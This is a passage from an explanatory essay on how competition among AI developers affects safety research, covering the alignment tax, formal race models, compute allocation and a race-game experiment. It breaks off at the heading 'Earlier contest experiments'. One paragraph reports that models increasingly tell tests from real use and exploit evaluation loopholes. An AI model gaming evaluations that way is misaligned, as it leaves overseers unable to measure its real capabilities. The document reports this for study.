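# How competition between AI developers affects safety research

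## Safety research, capability research and what they compete for

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Each company has limited computing power, skilled staff and time before a rival releases something better, and must divide these between making its models more capable, selling them and making them safe. People who study AI disagree about how competition affects that division. Some expect competition to displace safety work. Others point out that customers want reliable products, so much safety work may pay for itself.

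Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether or not it also makes them more useful. For example, a team might test whether a model will give a stranger working instructions for making a nerve agent, then train it to refuse. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. An example is developing a training method that halves the errors in the code a model writes. A single project can have both aims.

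### Work that does both

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers interested in safety wanted models to do what people intend, and customers turned out to want the same thing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, found that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in model size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the leading developers probably adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it, rather than out of concern about catastrophe.

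Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that RLHF was safety research, though some people conclude that it never really was. This is partly because later safety methods built on RLHF, and partly because developers may invest more in safety once they see that it makes models more valuable.

Capability spillover is an improvement in general capability that results from safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which calls such effects "capabilities externalities", uses truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by being less confident where it is likely to be wrong, or by not asserting what it believes to be false. Getting more facts right makes the model better at almost everything, so a researcher who wants a clear gain in safety would do better to work on confidence and honesty. Capability work can also improve safety.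 Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, raises accuracy and also makes the model more robust to unusual inputs. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* therefore sets the fairly demanding standard that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary capability progress would have anyway.

Anthropic sorts its projects into three groups, which gives some idea of which kinds of research make money. "Capabilities" covers anything that makes models generally better. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF, and Anthropic notes that these techniques are often economically valuable. "Alignment science" is the study of whether models really are aligned (whether they pursue what their developers and users intend) and whether the training techniques work as well as they seem to.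 Finding that a popular technique fails may greatly benefit the public, but such a finding is harder to sell.

Some researchers reject the division between safety and capability research. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* quotes a machine-learning academic who considers almost all AI researchers to be safety researchers, since they all try to understand how things work. Under that definition, competition could hardly draw AI researchers away from safety research, because almost all of them would be doing it whatever they worked on.

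### Compute, staff and time before release

Safety research and capability research compete for skilled staff and for compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. A thousand chips running safety tests for a week cannot be used that week to train the next model or answer paying customers. An engineer who can work out why a large training run failed could often also work out why a safety method fails on a large model, but cannot do both at once. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* lists a safety team's headcount, its share of compute and its budget for collecting data among the factors that determine how safe an organisation's systems are. It also lists whether people get any reward for improving safety without also improving capabilities.

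Time before release is the third resource. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and gave safety research priority over a public launch, so for a while it had a product it was not selling. Testing also seems to be getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants as much assurance as before probably needs longer testing or better tests, which take staff to design.

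Developers still bear the cost of safety work if they put it off until after release. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimates that engineers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. Adding a safety feature near the end costs more and is sometimes impossible.

This matters more in a development race, where being first brings a large reward and caution slows developers down. Suppose two companies are each about to offer a programming assistant to the same banks, which will sign three-year contracts with whichever company arrives first. Another month of testing could cost a company three years of sales. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes how the possible gain from being first can lead firms, laboratories and states to accept more risk.

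Competition does not necessarily reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several factors that can change the outcome, including legal liability, coordination between developers and the commercial benefits of a reliable system. Expert comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, differ on how competition affects safety. One predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Another holds that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn against the whole industry.

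*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation of the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Within a given month the pool is more or less fixed, and an hour of compute used for one kind of research is unavailable for the other. Over several years the pool can grow, because revenue from capable models buys more chips and pays more researchers, some of whom may work on safety. A company's safety team can therefore grow every year while becoming a smaller share of the company.

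### Paying the alignment tax and reducing it

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safe, compared with the best system it could build otherwise. For example, a model imposes a small tax on a user when it refuses a harmless question about mixing cleaning products because the question resembles a dangerous one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, while at the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between an unsafe system and none. Real cases should fall somewhere between, but safety measures can also improve performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reported that its larger models wrote code better when given a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

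Writers use the term for different quantities, and a figure for one is a poor guide to another. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures only how much usefulness a model loses on harmless requests, and notes that earlier work used "safety tax" for a loss in reasoning ability. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* includes delay and expense. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the idea, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent RLHF, with spreading the term. It also observes that a company may later wish it had taken precautions, but beforehand sees mainly the danger that a faster rival will win and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

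*AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) separates two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI systems aligned. Companies and governments can accept the tax, or agree among themselves that everyone will accept it, and work on policy and coordination makes this more likely. Technical researchers can instead reduce the tax, either by improving easily aligned kinds of algorithm until they perform as well as the rest, or by lowering the tax on the algorithms that developers already use.

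Suppose a developer sells a batch of model answers for $1.30 and pays $1.00 for the compute to produce it, leaving a margin of $0.30. It then adds a safeguard, a second model that reads every answer before the customer sees it, which raises the cost of serving by 20%, to $1.20. The 20% increase in cost reduces the margin by two-thirds, to $0.10, so the developer would have to sell three times as many batches to earn what it earned before.

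The developer can pay the tax by accepting a margin of $0.10, or by charging $1.50 and hoping that customers do not leave for a rival who still charges $1.30. If a law or an agreement required every rival to add the same safeguard, they could all raise their prices without losing customers to a less careful competitor. The developer's engineers might also reduce the tax by building a smaller checking model that adds only 5% to the cost, which would bring the margin back up to $0.25. If customers would pay $0.20 more for checked answers, adding the safeguard would create no commercial conflict.

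The outcome also depends on how hard the developer's rivals press it. At a price of $2.00 the same safeguard would cut the margin from $1.00 to $0.80, a loss of one-fifth. Competition that drives the price down toward the cost makes an identical safeguard weigh far more heavily on profit. (The example covers running costs only. A study of how models deceive people, which never touches the product, leaves the margin at thirty cents and competes for staff and compute instead.)

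*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concludes that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. That is a reason to prefer research that reduces the tax, but Christiano accepts that such research can also do harm. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described alignment as part of what makes AI work at all. Progress on it makes AI systems "much more usable", and so contributes to other harms of AI, including its use by authoritarian governments. He still thought the work worthwhile, because it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped AI up by a year. He argued that this speedup could make alignment research harmful on balance only if the world were also using the time for other preparations, such as new laws and institutions.

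Research that reduces the tax can also be wasted through displacement, which happens when more capable general systems outperform an approach, make it unnecessary or have a design that it does not fit. A company might spend a year building a specialised program to detect threats in messages, and then find that the next general-purpose model does the job better after one sentence of instruction. Anthropic expects something similar. It calls its current plans short-term bets and warns against assuming that solutions to today's problems will work for future ones. It also mentions the opposite case, in which methods become useful only once models are more capable.

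### Whether safety research needs frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. If safety researchers need such models, then safety research depends on some capability research, and the two compete less than dividing a budget between them suggests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took roughly this position in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and said OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise, which makes sense only if the two can be told apart. He was therefore probably making the weaker claim that they advance together.

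Anthropic argued more fully in the same year for doing safety research on large models. The problems that concern it most might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of the danger. The company acknowledged that research done in the name of safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

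Critics dispute that safety is a good reason to advance capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argues that many important and neglected safety problems can be studied without any advance in capabilities, and that capability research is in no danger of neglect, so safety researchers can let the rest of the field improve the models and then use the results. The paper also considers the argument that a well-meaning developer should race to build powerful AI first, and finds it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep a large lead. Other critics go further and argue that capability gains mainly add risk, because each one brings new dangers and does little to help address them. Christiano, who does not oppose alignment work on current models, told the same interviewer that slower AI development would be quite good on balance.

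Andy Matuschak objects in his notes on Anthropic's essay that it never discusses incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to handle climate change very well later. These objections are reasons to want evidence from people with less at stake, but they don't show that the companies are wrong about what safety research requires.

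Each side is right about some of the work. Studying whether models can deceive their testers requires a model capable of doing so, whereas a mathematical proof about badly specified goals requires no model. Researchers can check published papers to see how much of the field resembles each case. Even when safety researchers need a frontier model, they do not have to build it themselves if the developer gives them enough access. Outsiders can usually query a released model, but they may not be able to inspect its internals or study it before release.

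The dispute therefore leaves three empirical questions. Does competition shift compute, staff and time from safety research to capability research? Which safety work conflicts with revenue, and which generates it? Which approaches to safety will still be useful once general systems are much more capable?

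## Formal models of the choice between speed and safety

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of AI races. The modeller decides what each developer wants and what it can choose, then works out what self-interested developers would do. This can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce or prevent a dangerous race, but not that real companies fit those assumptions. The probabilities of disaster in these models aren't forecasts, because they mostly follow from numbers the modellers picked.

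### A toy race

Suppose n labs are each trying to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Each lab puts a share x of its effort into speed and the remaining 1 − x into safety. Its chance of winning is its x divided by the sum of all the labs' x, so a lab that puts twice as much into speed as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability equal to the winner's x. A lab scores 1 if it wins and its system causes no disaster, and 0 otherwise.

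If the other labs' shares add up to S, a lab that chooses x expects to receive

x(1 − x) / (x + S),

which is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that a win is safe. Raising x makes a win more likely but also more dangerous. The payoff is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

(1 − 2x)(x + S) = x(1 − x).

The labs are identical, so look for a solution in which they all choose the same x. Then S is (n − 1)x, and dividing both sides by x leaves n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, or

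x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

In equilibrium, where no lab can do better by changing only its own choice, two labs each put 1/3 of their effort into speed, three put 2/5 and five put 4/9. The probability of disaster equals this share, since all the labs choose the same one and any of them could win. Adding more labs never raises the share above 1/2, because a lab gains nothing from a win that ends in disaster.

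With two labs, each expects a payoff of 1/3. If both could hold x close to zero, each would still win half the time and would expect almost 1/2. But if one lab alone cuts its x to 0.10, its rival's best reply is to slow down from 0.33 to about 0.23. The rival then wins 70% of the time, and the cautious lab's expected payoff falls from 1/3 to 0.27.

Labs might also suffer from a disaster that they did not cause. Let a disaster cost both of two labs an amount D, whichever of them wins. If the rival chooses y, the expected payoff becomes

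[x(1 − x) − D(x² + y²)] / (x + y),

and the same steps give x = 1/(3 + 2D). When D is 1, so that a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good, each lab puts 1/5 into speed. When D is 10, each puts in 1/23. A large enough shared loss makes even selfish competitors careful.

That conclusion holds only if each lab believes its own choices affect the danger. If the winner's system were equally dangerous whatever the labs did, D would lower every lab's payoff by the same amount without changing any lab's decision, and each would put everything into speed. The toy race also leaves out any penalty for delay. In the model, a lab without rivals would put nearly all its effort into safety, but a real monopolist would still have investors to pay and customers waiting.

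### What rivals know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that economists still build on. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A large μ makes differences in capability large compared with anything a team can gain by reducing safety, while under a small μ the team that takes the most risk usually wins.

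The model also includes a measure of hostility between teams, called enmity (e). A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds safely. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 in a race of two and 1/5 in a race of five. Once μ reaches en, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning so little that every team takes full precautions.

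The surprising result concerns information. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. Such a team is fairly unlikely to win, because every other team would have to be weak too. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. Teams in this model are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But with low enmity and a low μ, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

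Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak and therefore reckless team wins. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge in most circumstances.

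Their teams choose once, without seeing what anyone else has chosen. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other over time, and find that this visibility then tends to help. Each firm keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. Beyond a certain level, the danger outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. If both firms are rational, know this about each other and see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that level, because whoever stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too.

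The argument fails if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then fall far behind before its rival notices, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. The argument also fails if each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be the kind that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can discourage firms from stopping first, because each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Only much faster detection makes stopping first attractive again.

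In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advocated pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-maximising firms would do this without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and a wider gap never makes it less likely.

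Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous it is for capabilities to get ahead of safety. If the hazard is low, they race. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms pace themselves. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal models for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts.

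These results offer some hope that rivals could restrain themselves, but both models assume that the firms know how large the hazard is. Two firms that wrongly believed the hazard was low would race in conditions where well-informed firms would slow down. Restraint therefore depends on good evidence about the danger, and producing that evidence is one purpose of safety research.

### More firms and richer firms

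*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines market structure in a model where firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the probability of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share the industry's resources, they shift toward speed, which raises the risk of doom.

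In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In an account of the work published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* addresses a similar puzzle, why the governments of the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe.

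The toy race has a similar break-even point, but it concerns taking part in the race rather than the value of winning it. With n labs and a shared loss, the equilibrium is x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + nD). When D = 1, each lab's expected payoff is 1/5 with two labs, zero with three, and −1/7 with five. All five would prefer that nobody had started. But a lab that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to the shared loss if the other four race, so its expected payoff falls to −3/11.

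In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical market size. Below it, extra resources can reduce the risk because each firm can work on safety as well as capability. Above it, they raise the risk, presumably because firms put too much of the increase into speed to keep up with competitors. A government that restricted every firm's computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

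A believable promise to go slowly can also help, because rivals respond by slowing down. In the two-lab toy race with D = 1, suppose one lab binds itself to an x of 0.15 instead of 0.20. Its rival's best reply is 0.18. The probability of disaster falls from 20% to about 17%, and payoffs rise from 0.20 to 0.22 for the lab that made the promise and to 0.28 for its rival. The promise has to be binding because, once the rival has slowed down, the first lab would do better to speed up again.

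*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much faster labs go when they compete. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

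The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, which the paper takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper then asks how strongly labs must respond to the commercial prize in order to choose that speed. So it does not establish that competition makes real labs go this fast. It shows that if they would go this fast, ordinary impatience and indifference to the risk they impose on others cannot explain it, and the contest for first place has to explain most of the rest. (When the paper assumes a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed at all.)

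The contest and each lab's disregard for the hazard it imposes on others both make catastrophe more likely under racing than under the common rule. The share of this gap attributed to the contest depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

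The paper also finds that requiring safety work is not a substitute for limiting speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety but could race as before, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to only 53.6%. If one lab alone adopts the slower common pace, its rivals respond by slowing down part of the way, much as in the toy race.

In theory, publishing all capability findings immediately would work much better. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research created, so self-interest would lead them all to slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Actual open releases fall well short of this because labs release late and keep some research private.

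### When safety lowers costs

In all of these races, caution slows a lab down and earns it nothing from customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a different kind of safety and assumes that it can earn a company money from customers. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, and the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training data, which makes mistakes rarer.

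Tsoy represents an agency's cost per unit sold as a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the avoidable accident cost, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that cost. The provider's data help every agency but suit each agency less well than data it collects itself. The provider first decides how much to invest. It then bargains with each agency over fees, the agencies make their own safety investments, and they compete for customers.

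Competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. This gives each agency a reason to invest, but the business it takes from others adds nothing to the industry total. Suppose there are five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the accident cost. Under the formulas, each agency then aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

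In the same example, however, the agencies aim for slightly less safety data than would maximise market welfare. Market welfare here is the industry's profit plus the benefit to consumers, and it leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Going from two agencies to five also lowers the amount of safety data each aims for by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from a given reduction in cost. The total amount of safety data can still rise when there are many agencies, because the provider then has more customers who will pay for a safer model.

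The provider may invest too little in safety. It suffers no direct loss from accidents and gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates, so the agencies keep part of the benefit of its spending. Together they would be willing to pay it to do more, but each bargains separately. Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so the model is more reassuring about the businesses that use frontier models than about the companies that build them. It also excludes catastrophic risks, whose harm would fall largely on people who are not party to any of these contracts.

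The toy race can include safety that sells. Let an hour of safety work help a lab win v times as much as an hour spent on speed, because some customers prefer the more reliable system. A lab's chance of winning is then proportional to x + v(1 − x), and two labs with no shared loss settle on

x = (1 − 3v) / (3(1 − v)).

At v = 0 this is 1/3, as before. At v = 1/5 it falls to 1/6, and once v reaches 1/3 both labs put everything into safety and compete on that alone. Five labs do the same once v reaches 4/9. So competition need not reduce safety, even in a winner-takes-all race, if safety work is reasonably useful for winning. I expect v to vary a great deal between projects. It is probably high for stopping a chatbot from inventing refund policies, and probably close to zero for studying whether future models would deceive their testers.

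### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Most models of AI races leave out the compute that serves customers, although a lab could expand safety research by taking compute from there instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares how much is lost by taking it from each. The paper uses the same takeoff period and much of the same data as the model of three racing labs, but it has a single lab and a regulator who divides the lab's compute. At the start, 50% of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

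The model includes a continuing danger from using AI systems at a given level of capability and a separate danger from training more capable ones. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A year of this research at the original 5% share cuts every later hazard by almost two-thirds. The regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe, but may not reduce the services customers receive during the takeoff period by more than 11.5%, or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

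If a lab takes the extra compute for safety research from what it uses to serve customers, capability research can continue at its old pace. Safety's share of compute can then rise from 5% to a constant 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety research early works better. The best schedule that Gan tested starts with more than a third of compute in safety research, then reduces the share until it is back at 5% halfway up the capability scale. This lowers the probability from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Safety knowledge gained early protects at every later stage, and customers lose less early on because the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them.

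If the lab takes safety compute from capability research instead, each extra unit cuts the hazard by 25% more, because slower progress also gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate. But customers then wait longer for the best models, and for the compute that the lab will no longer need for capability research once the period ends. Which source is better depends on how much of that compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, they would receive 95% of the lab's compute afterwards, and it is better to take safety compute from customers now. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45%, and the lab should take safety compute from capability research as well. The break-even share is 63.5%.

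Several assumptions can move that threshold far enough to reverse the answer. If capability research already takes more than 64% of compute, or if its pace responds only weakly to compute, slowing it loses little time and should be worthwhile however much compute customers can use. The same holds if customers get rapidly diminishing value from extra compute. Published estimates of how labs divide their compute fall on both sides of 64%.

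The fall from 75% to 51% depends most on how productive safety research is, and there is little evidence about that. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, based on a reinterpretation of a judgement in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning continues without any dedicated compute. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would cut the hazard by less than taking compute from customers does. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

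The model includes competition only as a 12-month limit on delay, which represents a competitor catching up. A real lab that took compute from its customers would keep its place in the capability race but could lose those customers to a rival, along with the revenue that pays for its next chips. If it slowed capability research instead, it would keep its customers at first but might lose them when a rival released a better model. Gan counts the services that customers lose but not the effect of either choice on the lab's market position. A lab acting alone would have to weigh both losses, whereas a regulator could apply the same rule to every lab.

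Gan also tests rules that a regulator must fix before knowing how safety research works. When safety work does not advance capability, the best fixed rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would achieve with similar rules. When it does, the shortfall reaches 5.9 points at the baseline budget, if customers can use all the freed compute. Capability gains from safety research offset some of the delay and lost services it causes, so a regulator who knew about them could require more of it. In that case, learning whether safety work advances capability is worth more than learning whether it is unusually unproductive.

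## Experiments with simulated races and surveys of researchers

Experiments put people in races like those in the formal models and record their choices, while surveys collect AI researchers' views of the real race. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. The players in the main AI race experiment were members of the public competing for a few pounds, and the surveys record opinions about priorities and risks, not how any company spends its money.

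### A race game for pairs of players

For the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player played a company racing the other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each then saw the other's choice, earnings, risk and progress. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

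Players earned units of an experimental currency, with 100 units worth £2. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, and tied players received 50 each.

Winners, including players who tied, could also have a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

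The paper's formulas give these expected earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

In the 10% group, choosing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. In the other two groups, a player who must stick to one option does best by matching the rival. Two players in these groups who always choose Unsafe earn far less than two who always choose Safe, but neither Unsafe player gains by switching alone.

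Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes always choosing Safe hard to sustain. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice gives a lead of half a step, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round game in the 60% group, the risk of a setback from that choice is less than 7%.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

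The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, committing to them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither hypothesis was supported. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe choices.

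The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two groups behaved, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. One caption in the paper reverses the difference between the groups. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the regressions, which also account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. In the 10% group, 69% of the players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that raising the private risk made people more careful.

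The paper's better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. Such analyses are useful for suggesting ideas, but anyone who looks at enough patterns in a dataset will find some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy an opponent who chose Unsafe. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. The result holds in all the main regressions that include the opponent's last choice. It is weaker in a separate analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, where it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). But because players were paired at random, that baseline may reflect their influence on each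 other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was just significant in the full regression that included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), but not in the one that left it out (p = 0.113). When a player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimated effect reverses, and players further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The simpler regressions, which assume that position has the same effect in all situations, find no significant effect. A real effect could be hard to detect in this data because people who like choosing Unsafe also tend to get ahead.

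Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as the effect of one round on the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The second round would allow a cleaner test, because neither player had seen the other act before the first round, which made the opponent's first choice effectively random. But the paper's regressions pool the second round with all the later ones.

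The paper also includes an evolutionary model, in which simulated players adopt strategies that earn more. Two of the strategies are fixed, and two copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and one with Unsafe. The model reproduces the rough pattern across the three groups, but the researchers chose its strategies after seeing how people had played, and it fits best when earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread. It is therefore a possible explanation of the results rather than further evidence for them.

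### Why the game cannot isolate competition

The experiment varied only the maximum risk. Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize, so no group faced weaker competition that could serve as a comparison. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would have chosen it without a rival. They might well have chosen it often, since two Unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two Safe ones, even without counting the prize. To measure the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed some participants to play alone for similar money, or some pairs to race for a much smaller prize.

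A setback in the game cost only the winner, who lost their own earnings, but a serious AI accident could injure people who never chose to take part. A developer that cared only about profit would ignore whatever part of that harm it did not have to pay for, so it would have less reason for caution than the players did. On the other hand, some players who gambled with their own £2 might have refused to gamble with a stranger's.

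Losing also protected players completely, because only winners could suffer a setback. In the 90% group, a player facing a constantly Unsafe rival could choose Safe once, copy the rival from then on, and stay half a step behind with no risk. Losing would not protect a lab from a disaster that harmed every developer. In the formal models with a shared loss, a cautious lab remains exposed to whatever its rival does. An experiment could test the effect of a shared loss by cancelling both players' earnings, or a donation to charity, whenever the winner suffered a setback.

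The players' average age was 28, and 44% of them were South African. Each player decided alone, within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. A company's decision to release a model involves many people, including lawyers, and the company can talk to its rivals and governments. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to an opponent in a short game than about how much risk an AI company would accept.

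### Earlier contest experiments

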